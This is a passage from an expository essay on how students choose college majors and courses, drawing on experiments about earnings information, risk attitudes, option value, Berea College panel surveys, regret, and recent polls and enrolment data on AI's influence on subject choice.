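The loss of effort matters more because it may make the trial less reliable. Suppose the biology trial's drawbacks add up to 5 points for our student, and the risk to her transcript accounts for 2 of them. Pass/fail grading would remove that risk and raise the trial's net value from 1 point to 3. But each percentage point of reliability is worth 0.3 points, so the gain would disappear if working less made the trial right 73 per cent of the time instead of 80. A student who takes a course pass/fail should still do the problem sets and ask the instructor what grade she would have earned.

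Course-shopping periods, in which students attend classes for a week or two before they enrol, have been studied much less. Rigorous evidence on whether they lead to better choices of subject is hard to find, and one college's experience with grades is weak evidence for any general policy. A college could learn more by randomly choosing which students may take one unfamiliar course without a letter grade, then following both groups until graduation.

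A student who has a shopping period can use it to try a course with little commitment. On the earlier guesses, a single lecture gives her the right signal 60 per cent of the time and is worth nothing to her on its own. If two weeks of classes and one attempted problem set raised that to 70 per cent, they would be worth 3 points. They would take perhaps ten hours and would not appear on her transcript.

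## Experiments on information, risk and open options

At West Point and St. Gallen, students were randomly assigned the subject they studied just before choosing a major, which changed their whole experience of that subject at once. Researchers who design their own experiments can change one thing at a time. Economists have mostly changed what students know about pay and jobs. Psychologists have studied how people behave when they can keep their options open, or when they must choose now for their future selves.

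### Telling students what graduates earn

Wiswall and Zafar (2011), in *Determinants of College Major Choice*, gave 488 New York University undergraduates a 90-minute online survey with essentially three steps.

1. Each student gave the percentage chance that she would graduate in each of four groups of majors, or drop out, and said what she would expect to earn in each case.
2. The survey showed her what American graduates in each group actually earned.
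3. A few minutes later she answered the first questions again.

The third step matters because students who expect high pay from a subject usually like it as well. When Wiswall and Zafar compared different students before anyone had seen the earnings figures, those who expected 1 per cent more pay from a major than from the humanities had 1.6 per cent higher odds of choosing it. When they compared each student's answers before and after seeing the figures, a few minutes apart, the increase in odds fell to 0.15 per cent, an estimate too imprecise to rule out zero. Leaving out students who had revised their expected pay by more than $50,000 raised it to 0.28 per cent and made it more precise. Students' tastes change little in a few minutes, so most of the 1.6 per cent must have come from taste.

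A fuller model, which counted pay over a whole career, gave even smaller effects. If a major's pay rose by 10 per cent in every year of working life, a student's 30 per cent chance of choosing it would rise to 30.2 per cent at most. First- and second-year students responded a little more than third-years, who had less time to change majors.

Wiswall and Zafar call taste the dominant factor in choosing a major, but in their model taste is whatever remains after accounting for pay, ability, working hours and marriage prospects. It includes enjoyment of the coursework, what a student expects to like about the jobs, and the difficulty of changing major. They measured none of these directly.

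Students also applied the figures to themselves very cautiously. A student who had overestimated the average pay of economics graduates by 30 per cent lowered her own expected pay by only about 2 per cent. Some caution is sensible, since a student may have reason to think she isn't average. But in a companion paper, Wiswall and Zafar calculate that students would have gained far more if they had revised their beliefs by Bayes's rule.

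On average, the change in students' plans was worth as much to them as a 6.4 per cent rise in pay. The median gain was zero, though, because about a third of the students did not change their plans and 22 per cent moved to plans that looked worse by their own stated beliefs. A few very large gains pulled up the average. Excluding gains and losses above $20,000 a year lowers the average from about $6,300 a year to about $1,800.

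These were intentions that students stated minutes after reading the figures. The students attended a selective university and had mathematics scores around the 93rd percentile. Some may have given the answer they thought the researchers wanted. In a smaller follow-up in 2012, however, students' beliefs and plans were still closer to their second set of answers than to their first, which counts against that explanation.

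### From stated plans to real enrolment

Several teams have given similar information to students about to make a real choice, then looked up what those students enrolled in. Hastings, Neilson and Zimmerman (2015), in *The Effects of Earnings Disclosure on College Enrollment Decisions*, worked with the Chilean government. Kerr, Pekkarinen and colleagues (2020), in *Post-Secondary Education and Information on Labor Market Prospects*, reached students through Finnish high schools, and Carrell, Lusher and Rury (2020), in *Major Disappointment*, emailed students at the University of California, Davis. De Koning, Dur and Fouarge (2026), in *Correcting Beliefs about Job Opportunities and Wages*, used a careers programme for Dutch pupils aged 13 to 16 heading for vocational courses.

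| Country | Students in the trial | What some of them received | Effect on what they enrolled in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chile | 49,166 loan applicants | Past graduates' earnings and loan repayments, by degree | Typical earnings of chosen degrees up 1.4%; enrolment in the lowest-value third of degrees down 3.3% |
| Finland | Over 5,000 final-year pupils in 64 schools | A lesson and a leaflet on pay, employment and common jobs for 104 degrees | No detectable average effect |
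| United States | Over 13,000 undergraduates | One email on salary, job satisfaction or how closely jobs match the major | No detectable effect |
| Netherlands | 28,186 pupils in 243 schools | Job prospects, and sometimes wages, for five occupations they liked | Job prospects up to 2.4% better, hourly wages up to 1.4% higher |

Information can change a choice only if the student was wrong about something that mattered to her, and few students in Finland were. About a third of the pupils said that the prospects of their intended programme surprised them, and 19 per cent said the prospects were worse than they had thought. The pupils most likely to be disappointed, given their backgrounds, started applying to better-paid programmes, but there were too few of them to change the average.

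More students in Chile than in Finland had something to learn from the information. Applicants who planned to take a degree in the lowest-earning tenth overestimated its typical graduate's earnings by 139 per cent. The degrees that lost the most demand were often in fields such as cooking, sound engineering and tourism, and private companies typically ran them for profit. Among poorer students with low test scores, the information raised the typical earnings of the chosen degree by 3.2 per cent, more than twice the overall effect. Kerr and colleagues attribute the difference in results between the two countries to the students and the degrees on offer, since Finland's universities charge no tuition and the state negotiates how many places each programme has.

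The trial course showed the same pattern, changing nothing for 56 of every 100 students like ours. An average effect of 1 or 2 per cent can come from a large gain for a few people. A student who has already looked up the pay of biology graduates and found it roughly what she expected has little reason to think looking again will help.

Even students who learned something often kept their plans. Hastings and colleagues estimate that the information made applicants give earnings 32 per cent more weight, but enrolment changed much less because applicants also cared a great deal about particular institutions and subjects. Without their attachment to institutions, demand for their first choices would have been 73 per cent more sensitive to earnings. If that attachment reflects things they would go on to enjoy, they were right to keep their plans.

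### News, or a nudge of attention

The Davis trial is harder to explain, because 46 per cent of its first-year students changed major at some point and so were hardly set in their ways. Among students who had not yet declared, those who received the salary email went on to choose majors paying about $780 less than the others did, with a margin of error of about $1,400 either way. That rules out a gain of more than about 1 per cent. (The estimates for first-year students who already had a major are looser, with margins of about 8 percentage points on the share who switched.)

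In *Major Malfunction*, Conlon (2021) had found a large effect at another American state university, where students who received salary information about a field became about nine percentage points more likely to major in it. Carrell and colleagues suggest that a single email may be too weak, and they suspect that people who volunteer for experiments differ from other students.

De Koning and colleagues point out that students in Conlon's study moved towards the fields they had heard about whether the news was good or bad, and that the expected pay of their chosen majors did not rise. This looks more like an effect of attention than of knowledge. Students at West Point were also more likely to choose whatever subject they happened to be taking when they had to declare a major. A student who reads a well-made page about one major should read equally good pages about its rivals before drawing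 any conclusion.

The content of the information may matter as much as how it is delivered. De Koning and colleagues argue that average pay by field is too coarse, because so much depends on which job a graduate gets. Their pupils took a test of skills and personality that produced a shortlist of 20 occupations out of 353. Each pupil picked five and guessed their prospects, and pupils in randomly chosen schools then saw the true prospects. Records covering up to seven years show that the effect lasted. Among the roughly half of pupils with records who had graduated, those who had received the information held qualifications with job prospects up to 3.1 per cent better. Their wages were about 1 per cent higher, but that difference could be due to chance.

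Most of the change came from moves within a sector. A pupil who likes working with machines may gladly train for a related trade with more vacancies, but would never have switched to nursing. University students could likewise compare biology with biochemistry or environmental science before comparing it with accounting.

In *What Jobs Come to Mind?* (2023; final version June 2026), Conlon and Patel told first-year students at Ohio State University what share of each major's graduates work in various jobs. On average, students moved away from the major they had listed as most likely. The shift was about seven percentage points among those who had overestimated their chances of the best-known career in a "risky" major they were considering. A major counted as risky if its best-known career is rare and its other jobs pay poorly. Over the next two semesters, students who had overestimated their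 chances took about half a course less in the subject than those who had underestimated them, though that estimate is imprecise. According to Conversable Economist's *Major Stereotypes* (2026), students who got the figures also tended to stay undecided for longer and to end up in a different major from the one they had been leaning towards.

Nobody has yet shown that they ended up better off. The trials in the table don't show this for their students either, because their measures are averages for a subject or job, such as pay, vacancies or job satisfaction, rather than how things turned out for each student. If a Dutch pupil gave up a trade she would have loved for one that paid 1 per cent more, her switch would count as an improvement.

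Information can also lead students to leave. In a study of 2,222 first-year students in Germany, Behlen, Brade and colleagues (2026) gave some students salary figures and gave others the same figures with a warning that graduating late would cost them a year of that salary. Only the version with the warning changed what students expected to earn, and neither version made students progress faster. First-semester dropout rose by 5.9 percentage points among students who were already likely to drop out, but dropout rates had converged by the third semester. Most likely, some students who would have left anyway left sooner, which may have spared them a wasted year.

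### Trials about artificial intelligence

Figures on past graduates' pay are of little use to a student who expects artificial intelligence to change those graduates' jobs. Axios' *AI is making college students change majors* (April 2026) reports a poll in which 16 per cent of students, and 25 per cent of those in technology majors, said they had already changed major because of AI's possible impact. The students' stated reasons do not show whether they would have changed major anyway.

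Researchers registered several experiments in 2026 that could answer that. Chuan et al. (2026), in *Adapting to AI*, plan to tell undergraduates at a large state university how generative AI has changed various occupations, then track their courses, majors, graduation and jobs. Huang, Mao and Shi (2026), in *AI Information and High School Students' College Major Choices*, will assign whole classrooms to receive either this kind of information or general advice. *The Effects of Artificial Intelligence on Career Choice* describes a third trial, in which some participants learn the AI exposure of the fields they are considering. A German trial, *Career Choices under Incomplete Information*, will link students' answers to register data and runs until 2031. The registrations describe only the designs, and the most important results will take years.

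Experiments that inform students about AI will also be harder to interpret than the salary trials, in which researchers could check a student's belief against a known average. With AI, researchers are giving students a forecast, and Economic Innovation Group's *How Students and Recent Grads Are Responding to the Rise of AI* warns that measures of a job's exposure have many limitations. If the Ohio State pattern holds, students will discount such forecasts when they think about their own careers, which would be reasonable in this case.

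### Does caution steer the choice of major?

Expected pay may seem to matter little because the best-paid subjects are also risky. When Wiswall and Zafar assumed that students did not mind risk, their estimates of how strongly students respond to pay were several times higher. Testing how much caution matters requires knowing how cautious each student is.

Patnaik, Venator and colleagues (2020), in *The Role of Heterogeneous Risk Preferences, Discount Rates, and Earnings Expectations*, measured students' risk preferences and discount rates with two games at the end of the same New York survey. In the first, each student picked one of six coin-toss gambles, ranging from the safest to the riskiest. In the second, each student made ten choices between $3,000 in one month and a larger sum in seven months. Both games were hypothetical.

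From the first game they calculated a number θ for each student, which describes how sharply her utility flattens as her pay w rises:

utility = w^(1 − θ) / (1 − θ)

At θ = 0 she considers only the average, and at θ = 0.5 this is the square-root curve from the earlier examples. Suppose a major offers an even chance of a $60,000 or a $120,000 salary. The table gives the guaranteed salary she would find just as good.

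| Student | θ | Equally good certain salary |
|---|---|---|
| Goes by the average | 0 | $90,000 |
| Square-root utility | 0.5 | $87,400 |
| Average man in the survey | 1.38 | $82,900 |
| Average woman in the survey | 1.82 | $80,800 |
| Wiswall and Zafar's estimate from intended majors | 4.96 | $70,400 |

So typical students in the survey were much more cautious about pay than our square-root student. Women were more cautious than men, and the difference was statistically significant, but it comes to only about $2,000 on this gamble. Women were also slightly more patient.

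The last row comes from a different analysis of the same survey. Wiswall and Zafar worked backwards from the majors students said they would choose, and concluded that only extreme caution could explain them. They suspected that this was partly because their students leaned heavily towards the humanities, where students thought pay was least uncertain. A researcher who sees only the choices could therefore mistake a love of literature for a fear of risk.

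Students' caution, measured separately, explained little about which majors they favoured. More risk-averse students were somewhat more likely to favour the humanities, but the relationship could be chance, and Patnaik and colleagues found no systematic pattern among students of the same sex. They then modelled what would happen if each student expected every major to offer the same pay, pay growth and uncertainty as the humanities. The typical student's plans hardly changed. Even the most responsive tenth cut their chance of choosing economics or business by only 2.2 per cent or a little more. When the researchers instead assumed that all students were equally cautious and patient, as economists usually do, that figure was 12 per cent, which suggests that this assumption exaggerates how much pay matters.

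Before they saw any figures, women gave themselves a 24 per cent chance of majoring in economics or business, and men gave themselves 37 per cent. Differences in risk aversion, patience and expected pay explained almost none of this gap, so the rest had to come from differences in taste.

This adds to the doubt about whether Saks and Shore's wealthier students chose riskier majors because they minded the risk less. But the New York sample may be too small and too privileged to show a modest effect. Patnaik and colleagues also left out 78 students, about one in six, who had said they were more likely to earn over $85,000 than over $35,000. That is impossible, and the error shows how hard people find such questions.

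A more basic limit is that the coin tosses were about money. Our student worried that biology would bore her or be too hard for her, and a student who avoids a subject for that reason would appear in this model to have little taste for it. The experiment therefore gives good reason to doubt that fear of an uncertain salary determines many students' choice of major, at least among students like these, but it provides very little evidence about fear of a bad match.

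### Paying to stop a door from closing

Information and caution both concern how an option might turn out. In the theory of menus, having the option available also has value, and people may misjudge that value. In 2004 Jiwoong Shin and Dan Ariely tested this with a computer game. Each player had 100 clicks to use on three doors. Clicking on a door opened a room, where each further click paid a small random sum. For some players, a door they ignored shrank with every click they made elsewhere and vanished after 15 such clicks unless they clicked on it again.

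In Shin and Ariely's experiments, players earned money by clicking in rooms behind doors. When doors could vanish, players kept going back to save them. Each visit used up a click that could have earned money, and no room paid better on average than the others, so these players earned less. They kept going back even after practice and when they knew what the rooms paid. The last experiment suggested that they did so more because they disliked losing options than because they wanted flexibility.

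Other researchers have found the same basic tendency. In 2018 the psychologists Danielle Navarro, Peter Tran and Nicole Baz had people choose repeatedly among options with changing rewards. A standard learning model described participants' choices very well when the options were permanent, but not when neglected options could disappear.

Shin and Ariely mentioned college majors as options that close if a person puts no effort into them. The comparison is only partly apt, because their players had nothing to gain from another room. A student often doesn't know what she will want, and a course taken to keep a subject open teaches her something about it. So the room-mate who takes calculus because she has a 0.3 chance of needing it is not making the players' mistake.

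She would be making that mistake if she added a separate prerequisite for physics, worth 1 point to her once economics was open, because enrolment closed on Friday. The deadline is a reason to decide by Friday, but it does not make physics worth more to her. To judge the option without the deadline's influence, she can imagine that physics has already closed and the department offers to reopen it in exchange for a term's work. If she would turn down that offer, she should not take the prerequisite.

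### Liking what you cannot change

In work published in 2002, the psychologists Daniel Gilbert and Jane Ebert had students take a short photography course and make prints of their two best pictures. Each student kept one and gave up the other. Some could change their minds for several days, and the rest had to make a final choice on the spot. Those who could swap ended up liking their print less. Other students predicted no such difference, and in a related study about two-thirds preferred the course that let them change their minds.

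Gilbert and Ebert's explanation is that people start to find merits in an outcome once they are stuck with it, and don't foresee that they will. In 2011 the Dutch psychologist Lottie Bullens and her colleagues found that people who could still reverse a decision kept it on their minds and had less working memory for other things, which they offered as a possible mechanism.

Kreps's formula leaves this out because it counts only what a student ends up with, but it is easy to add. Starting in biology with the freedom to leave at a loss of 10 points was worth 66 points to our student, compared with 60 for committing to economics. If knowing she could leave reduced her enjoyment by 3 points however things turned out, biology would still be 3 points ahead. The reduction would have to exceed 6 points to change her choice.

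The photograph experiment cannot show how much being able to switch lowers students' satisfaction with their courses. The students chose between two of their own photographs, both of which they liked, and learned nothing new during the days when they could swap. The right to swap was therefore worth almost nothing, so any unease it caused was bound to show. A student learns a great deal from a year of biology, and she gains more by leaving a subject that makes her miserable than by exchanging one print for another. There is also a little evidence from real degrees. The English graduates in Malamud's study could hardly change subject, yet they rated their degrees no better than the Scottish graduates did.

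Still, a student can keep most of the benefit of being able to change courses without dwelling on the decision. She might choose one or two dates a year to reconsider, such as after exam results, and treat the matter as closed in between.

### Choosing three at once

Students often have to pick several courses in one sitting, months before they take them. In 1990, Itamar Simonson studied a similar choice using snacks. He offered students one of six snacks at the end of each of three weekly classes. Of those who chose each week, 9 per cent picked three different snacks, compared with 64 per cent of those who chose all three in the first week. Simonson thought that people choosing ahead were partly hedging, because they were unsure what they would feel like eating later.

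Daniel Read and George Loewenstein found the same effect in 1995, in the laboratory and at Halloween. Children who could take two sweets at one house all took two different kinds, while only about half of those who chose one sweet at each of two neighbouring houses took different kinds. One explanation they offered is that people choosing in advance imagine eating the same snack three times in a row, and forget that a week will pass in between.

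A student filling in a whole year's timetable may reason in the same way. Three economics courses look monotonous on the form, so she swaps one for art history, although by the spring she would happily have taken more economics. But the people choosing snacks already knew what they tasted like, and eating one taught them nothing about the others, whereas a course in a new subject can teach a student whether it suits her. In Malamud's example, two courses in a third subject were worth more than a third course in each of the first two, unless match quality counted for very little. The urge to vary can lead a student who would otherwise stick to what she knows to explore about as much as she should.

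Choosing a variety of courses serves a student badly once she has explored enough, or when the variety is only among subjects she already knows and likes less. If she can enrol term by term, she doesn't have to guess what she will want later. She need only commit now to courses that fill up early or lead on to others, and can choose the rest when she knows what she wants to study next. She will have to think about her choice each term and watch for a different error, because her last class, and how tired she was in it, will influence her.

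## What students expect, and how their expectations change

In the salary trials, researchers mostly compared what students believed or chose before and after a single piece of news. Studying how beliefs develop over a whole degree requires surveying the same students repeatedly. *Math or Science?* (Stinebrickner and Stinebrickner, 2011) uses the Berea Panel Study, which followed students who entered Berea College in Kentucky in 2000 and 2001. They answered ten to twelve surveys a year. Berea charges no tuition and takes mainly students from low-income families.

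At the start of each term, students estimated the percentage chance that they would finish with a major in each of seven groups, such as science, business or education. Most surveys ask only for an intended major, which hides how sure students are. If every entrant gave science a 51% chance and these estimates were accurate, all would name science, but about half would graduate in something else. A researcher who knew only their intended majors would wrongly conclude that half had misjudged themselves.

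### How sure entrants are of their subject

On entry, the Berea students gave an average chance of 0.60 to the group they thought likeliest, and only 0.43 to the group they finally chose. Just 5 per cent were already certain of the group they ended up in. Their uncertainty fell at a fairly steady rate, and there was no single term in which most of them made up their minds. By the middle of the third year, the average student gave her likeliest group a chance of 0.84.

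The figure of 0.43 sounds low, but students who judged their chances well could produce it. Suppose a student gives 0.6 to science and 0.2 each to business and education, and these chances are right. Six times in ten she ends up in science, having given it 0.6, and four times in ten she ends up in one of the others, having given it 0.2. On average she will have given her final group 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.44. That is the figure for the 371 Berea students who answered both on entry and in the third year. (Students differed in how sure they were, which would raise the average somewhat if they all judged correctly, so there is room for a little overconfidence.)

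Students overestimated their chance of majoring in science, which included mathematics. On entry they put it at 0.18 on average, as high as for any other group of majors, but by the middle of the third year they put it at 0.11. More than half of the drop came before the second year began, although nobody had to declare a major by then. The change was larger among men. On entry, 28 per cent of men and 16 per cent of women thought science was their most likely major, but by the third year the shares were 12 and 11 per cent.

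Students who left science did so mainly because of grades. They had started with much the same beliefs about their grades as the students who stayed, but by the third year their beliefs looked like those of students who had favored another subject all along. Stinebrickner and Stinebrickner find that they had learned they were less able in science than they had thought, not that they were unwilling to work at it. If nobody had learned anything about their ability during college, the share of science majors would have been up to 68 per cent higher.

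Our student may also be too optimistic in giving biology a 0.4 chance of suiting her. The average chance that the Berea students gave themselves of finishing with a science major fell by 38 per cent, and if she is equally overoptimistic, her 0.4 should be about 0.25. The trial that is right 80 per cent of the time would then be worth 1.5 points instead of 6, less than the 5 points she would give up for it. This is a rough correction, since finishing with a science major is not the same as being suited to science, and the figures come from one college more than twenty years ago. But she can ask her own university how many of the students who start in biology stay.

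### How much they learn about pay

Gong (2020) used the Berea answers to measure how unsure students were about what they would earn at 28 if they graduated. The work is in *Relaxing the Rational Expectations Assumption*, a thesis partly written with the same two economists. The table covers 246 students who answered at all five points. The share resolved is the fall in the variance, which is the square of the standard deviation.

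| | Average standard deviation of expected pay | Share of the initial uncertainty resolved |
|---|---|---|
| On entry | $10,100 | |
| After one year | $9,100 | 19% |
| After two years | $8,400 | 31% |
| After three years | $8,300 | 33% |
| At graduation | $8,300 | 33% |

Other assumptions about the shape of students' beliefs raise the final figure to at most 36 per cent. Either way, the students did most of their learning about future earnings in their first two years. A student who waits longer than that to choose a subject, hoping to find out what she will earn, will probably learn little more before she graduates.

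An entrant's doubts about her grades and major together explain only 19 to 27 per cent of her uncertainty about pay. Much of the rest seems to come from the job search. More than 80 per cent of students near graduation preferred a job that required a degree in their own area, and on average they would have wanted about 47 per cent more pay to take one that accepted any degree. Yet they thought they had only about a 50 per cent chance of getting the job they preferred in the first year, and nearly a 20 per cent chance of getting one that needed no degree.

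These figures cover only students who graduated. In the first year, entrants as a whole resolved 7 to 9 per cent of their uncertainty, compared with 15 to 17 per cent among those who went on to graduate. The average entrant may therefore learn less about pay than the table suggests.

### Undervaluing the right to leave

Students might still misjudge the value of being able to act on what they learn. Gong, Stinebrickner and Stinebrickner (2020), in *Perceived and Actual Option Values of College Enrollment*, estimated what the option to drop out was worth to 337 Berea students. Its actual value averaged $25,040, while the value implied by the students' own beliefs averaged $8,670.

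In their model the option value depends on two quantities. One is σ, which measures how far a student's estimate of the gain from finishing college is likely to move before she has to decide. The other is P, her chance of dropping out. If the news follows a bell curve and P is below one half, then

option value = σ × (φ(z) + P × z)

where z is the point on the standard bell curve with a share P of the curve to its left, and φ(z) is the height of the curve at that point. The value rises with P up to one half.

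About 35 per cent of the students left without graduating, which gives an option value of 0.238σ. On entry, they had put the average chance of leaving at only 15 per cent, which gives 0.076σ, less than a third as much. They accurately estimated how much they would learn about their earnings. The gap arose because they overestimated how much better finishing college would be than leaving, and so underestimated how likely they were to want to leave.

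For a student who expects to finish, the value of enrolling is the gain she expects from finishing plus the option value. The Berea students overestimated the expected gain by more than they underestimated the option value, so underestimating option value does not imply that too few people go to college. The researchers could compare the two errors because they had students' own probabilities, whereas Stange had to assume that the men in his data judged their chances correctly.

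Gong and colleagues estimated the value of being free to leave college, not of being free to change subject. Berea students seem to have been more realistic about their subjects than about graduating, since they gave their most likely subject group only a 0.60 chance. But overconfidence about a subject would be harmful. Suppose our student wrongly believed that biology had a 0.9 chance of suiting her. She would value starting in biology at 86 points if she could switch at a loss of 10 points, and at 84 if she had to stay, so the freedom to switch would seem worth only 2 points. She would then accept a scholarship worth 3 points that bound her to biology. Because the true chance is 0.4, she would average 57 points, including the scholarship, instead of the 66 she would average if she stayed free to switch.

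### Learning from grades at Northwestern

In *How Do College Students Form Expectations?*, Zafar (2009) studied how students change their minds when their results surprise them. He surveyed 161 second-year students at Northwestern University in Illinois and questioned 117 of them again about a year later. In the first survey, students estimated the chance that their grade average at the end of the spring would be at least as high as it was at the time of the survey.

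Zafar measured each student's surprise by scoring the outcome 1 if it happened and 0 if it did not, then subtracting the chance the student had given it. A student who said 80 per cent has a surprise of 0.2 after succeeding and −0.8 after failing. The average was −0.23, so students had overstated their chances by 23 percentage points on average. Women and men were about equally overconfident.

The students revised their forecasts of the next year's grades in the right direction, but only after a surprise of more than 0.5 either way. Zafar describes their revisions as broadly consistent with Bayes's rule. As the rule implies, students who had been least sure of an outcome revised their beliefs about it most. For most outcomes, students gave more weight to their earlier beliefs than to the new information.

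This is a lenient test, since many sensible ways of learning would pass it. Bayes's rule also has no threshold below which news can be ignored, although a sample of 117 may be too small to detect minor revisions. Students were right not to react strongly to one set of grades if, as Arcidiacono and colleagues estimate, ability accounts for only about a third of the unpredicted variation in them. Their initial overconfidence probably matters more for choosing a subject than any error in how they revised their beliefs.

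Fourteen of the 117 students changed major between the surveys. The main reasons they gave were losing interest in their original major, becoming interested in another and finding the original too hard. At the start, they had higher hopes for that major than other students did, but ordinary hopes for the alternatives. So they seem to have left mostly out of disappointment, like the Berea students who left science. Fewer than half of the 14 raised their grades by switching, and the average gain was about 0.17 of a grade point. With so few people, these findings are all tentative.

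Students learned about other subjects unevenly. When grades surprised them in their own major, they also revised the grades they expected in other majors, including ones they had never pursued. But their guesses about graduates' starting salaries became more accurate only for their own major, and they kept underestimating salaries in the others. A student thinking of leaving a subject she now knows well may therefore know no more about the alternatives than she did a year ago, so it would help her to look them up before switching.

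About 30 per cent of American undergraduates change major within three years, according to federal data cited in *Let 17-year-olds change their minds* (vandenBerg, 2026). The article also cites a meta-analysis of 66 studies which found that vocational interests become much more stable between the ages of 18 and 22. vandenBerg has a stake in the argument, as president of Ohio Wesleyan University, which does not let students declare a major until their second year. The finding about interests also has two possible explanations, since students may be discovering tastes they already had or forming new ones. Their answers to a question about probabilities would look much the same in either case.

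### How students pick single courses

The Berea and Northwestern students were predicting their majors, but Babad and Tayeb (2003) studied choices between courses in *Experimental analysis of students' course selection*. They gave 1,007 advanced undergraduates at an Israeli university descriptions of 12 imaginary courses and had them pick five in order. The descriptions covered every combination of high or low learning value (how interesting and challenging the course was), a lively or dull lecturer, and three levels of difficulty.

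Learning value mattered most to the students, followed closely by the lecturer's style. They avoided hard courses unless they had no choice. Two of the twelve courses were ideal, students rejected two, and the other eight were compromises to varying degrees. Older students and those with better grades chose more hard courses and more courses with high learning value.

Only three of the 12 courses in the design combine high learning value with a lively lecturer, and one of those is hard. A student who wants to avoid hard courses has to compromise by her third choice, and every student has to by her fourth. Real timetables have a similar effect. In a 2001 study, Babad asked students about the first and last courses they had chosen for their actual programmes. They tended to choose the first for what they would learn, and cared more about ease and convenience when they chose the last.

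This habit has a drawback for a student who is exploring. She learns more about whether a course suits her from a demanding one that few unsuited students enjoy than from one that nearly everybody enjoys. If she fills her compulsory places first and gives the last free one to whatever looks easy, she may never take the course that would tell her most. She could reserve a place for it before filling the rest. The 12 descriptions also told students exactly how good the lecturer and the material would be, which students choosing real courses have to find out.

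Owen and Jensen, in *Social Learning and Course Choice*, surveyed about 1,000 students in 60 classes at a small, selective American college in 2002, at least two-thirds of the way through the term. On a scale from 1 to 5, interest in the subject scored 4.0 as a reason for taking the course. A varied timetable came next at 2.9, followed by the professor's reputation at 2.8, while help with getting a job scored 2.2. Interest was as important to first-year students as to final-year students, but the professor's reputation mattered much more to students in the later years.

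Students in their first two years relied more on advisers, family and what they had done at school, while older students relied more on their own experience of the subject or the professor. In group interviews, some first-years said they had picked courses from the catalogue while waiting in line to register. One older student said he asked for advice from people "more like me", which is a sensible way to make it more reliable.

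This experience seems to have helped only a little. Students rated how well the course matched their skills and interests at 3.89 in the last two years and 3.76 in the first two. Both averages are probably too high, because students who had dropped a course were not there to rate it. They still suggest that most individual courses turn out reasonably well, so a student need not agonize over each one.

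### Why regret does not prove a bad choice

Years after finishing their studies, many people wish they had chosen a different subject. In 2017 Gallup and the Strada Education Network reported that 36 per cent of American adults who had studied beyond high school would choose a different major if they could start again. In the Federal Reserve's 2021 survey of American households, nearly half of those who had studied humanities or arts wished they had chosen another field, compared with about a quarter of those who had studied engineering.

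A person can regret a choice that was right when she made it. Our student was right to commit permanently to economics, although there was a 0.4 chance that biology would have suited her better. If students exactly like her later found out which subject suited them better, 40 per cent could regret choosing economics, even though they had all decided correctly. If they had ignored the odds and taken biology, 60 per cent would regret it, and the rest would be pleased with a bad decision that had turned out well.

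The answers also depend on what people imagine they gave up. A history graduate who wishes she had studied engineering may be picturing an engineer's salary without the mathematics or the real chance that she would have dropped out. She may also care more about pay now than she did at nineteen. Some poor choices leave no regret, because people can come to like what they can no longer change, as the students did with their photographs.

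The differences between fields are a little more informative, since humanities students were probably not just twice as unlucky as engineers. But students who choose the humanities may value different things, and they usually earn less afterwards. If they knew about the lower pay and accepted it, their regret is the result of a gamble that went badly, but if they did not know, it is evidence of a mistake that better information could have prevented.

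Researchers could test whether students underestimate the risk of regret by asking them, when they choose, how likely they are to wish later that they had chosen differently. If entrants said 15 per cent and 36 per cent later regretted their subject, they would have been overconfident, as the Berea students were about dropping out. If they said 36 per cent, their expectations would have matched the outcome. In the meantime, the figures give students a reason to ask graduates of a subject what they regret. Hearing that the work was boring is more useful than hearing that it paid badly, because anyone can look up the pay.

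### Artificial intelligence as a reason to change plans

AI has given students a further reason to doubt what their subjects will be worth. Gallup's *College Students Weigh AI's Impact on Majors and Careers* reports an October 2025 poll of 3,801 American students, in which 42 per cent of those taking bachelor's degrees and 56 per cent of those taking two-year associate degrees had given at least a fair amount of thought to changing their major because of AI. According to Axios's breakdown by field, about 70 per cent of technology and vocational students had considered it, compared with 52 per cent of engineering students.

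Sixteen per cent of students, including 21 per cent of men and 12 per cent of women, said they had already changed majors because of AI. Shibu (2026), in *A Growing Number of College Students Are Switching Majors*, reports that 26 per cent of those who changed moved into social sciences, 17 per cent into business and 13 per cent into technology. Some students evidently see AI as a reason to study technology.

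*Nearly 1 in 3 College Students Are Changing Careers Over AI* (Stillman, 2026) reports similar results from a later poll by CNBC and SurveyMonkey (2026). In the August round, 31 per cent of students had changed their career plans because of AI and 39 per cent had considered changing major. The two polls had different questions and respondents, so the gap between 42 and 39 per cent does not show that students have become less worried.

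Gallup recruited its respondents from an opt-in panel, and both polls mentioned AI in the question, which may have prompted students to name it. Gallup also did not ask for probabilities, so a student who sees a 90 per cent chance that AI will ruin her field and one who sees a 20 per cent chance may both have said they had given it "a fair amount" of thought.

Enrolment records do not depend on students' accounts of their motives. The National Student Clearinghouse Research Center's *Preliminary Fall Enrollment Trends* (2026) compares American enrolments in fall 2026 with those of a year earlier.

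| | Computer and information science | Health |
|---|---|---|
| Undergraduates, four-year colleges | −12.4% | +6.2% |
| Undergraduates, two-year colleges | −12.3% | +4.3% |
| Graduate students | −10.4% | +2.0% |

Total undergraduate enrolment rose by 0.6 per cent, so computing lost students to other subjects or failed to attract new ones. The decline had already begun by spring 2026, when computing enrolment was 8.4 per cent lower than a year before at four-year colleges and 11.2 per cent lower at two-year colleges, according to the National Student Clearinghouse Research Center's *Clearinghouse Enrollment Insights*.

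A fall of 12.4 per cent in one year is large for a four-year degree, because most students were already enrolled the year before. If the four years had been equal in size and nobody had changed major or dropped out, a fall this large would have required an intake about half the size of the class that had just graduated. Probably fewer students entered and more of those already enrolled left. The published totals do not separate these two effects, and the final figures, due in January, may differ.

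The National Student Clearinghouse's figures do not show why students left, and AI is only one possible reason. A Clearinghouse researcher quoted by KQED cites both AI and the falling number of international students. Visa restrictions and cancelled research funding reduced that number, mostly in master's programmes, so they explain the graduate figures better than the undergraduate ones. *Passion vs. paycheck* (Hanford-Ostmann and Barrett, 2026) also lists the cost of loans and a weaker job market as reasons. In fall 2025, the Clearinghouse found students moving towards applied, data-focused and health programmes, so they are not abandoning technical subjects in general.

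Students also disagree about what AI will do. In *Impacts of AI in Higher Education*, Sacerdote and Parris-Bacon (2026) surveyed 1,201 Dartmouth College undergraduates between June and September 2026, and 84 per cent thought AI was changing the nature of jobs in the field they hoped to enter rather than eliminating them. Dartmouth is highly selective, so its students may have less to fear from AI than most students.

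Students were very uncertain about their future pay long before AI. The Berea students, who entered college in 2000 and 2001, still had about two-thirds of their initial uncertainty when they graduated. AI adds to this uncertainty, and much of it will remain whichever courses a student takes next term.

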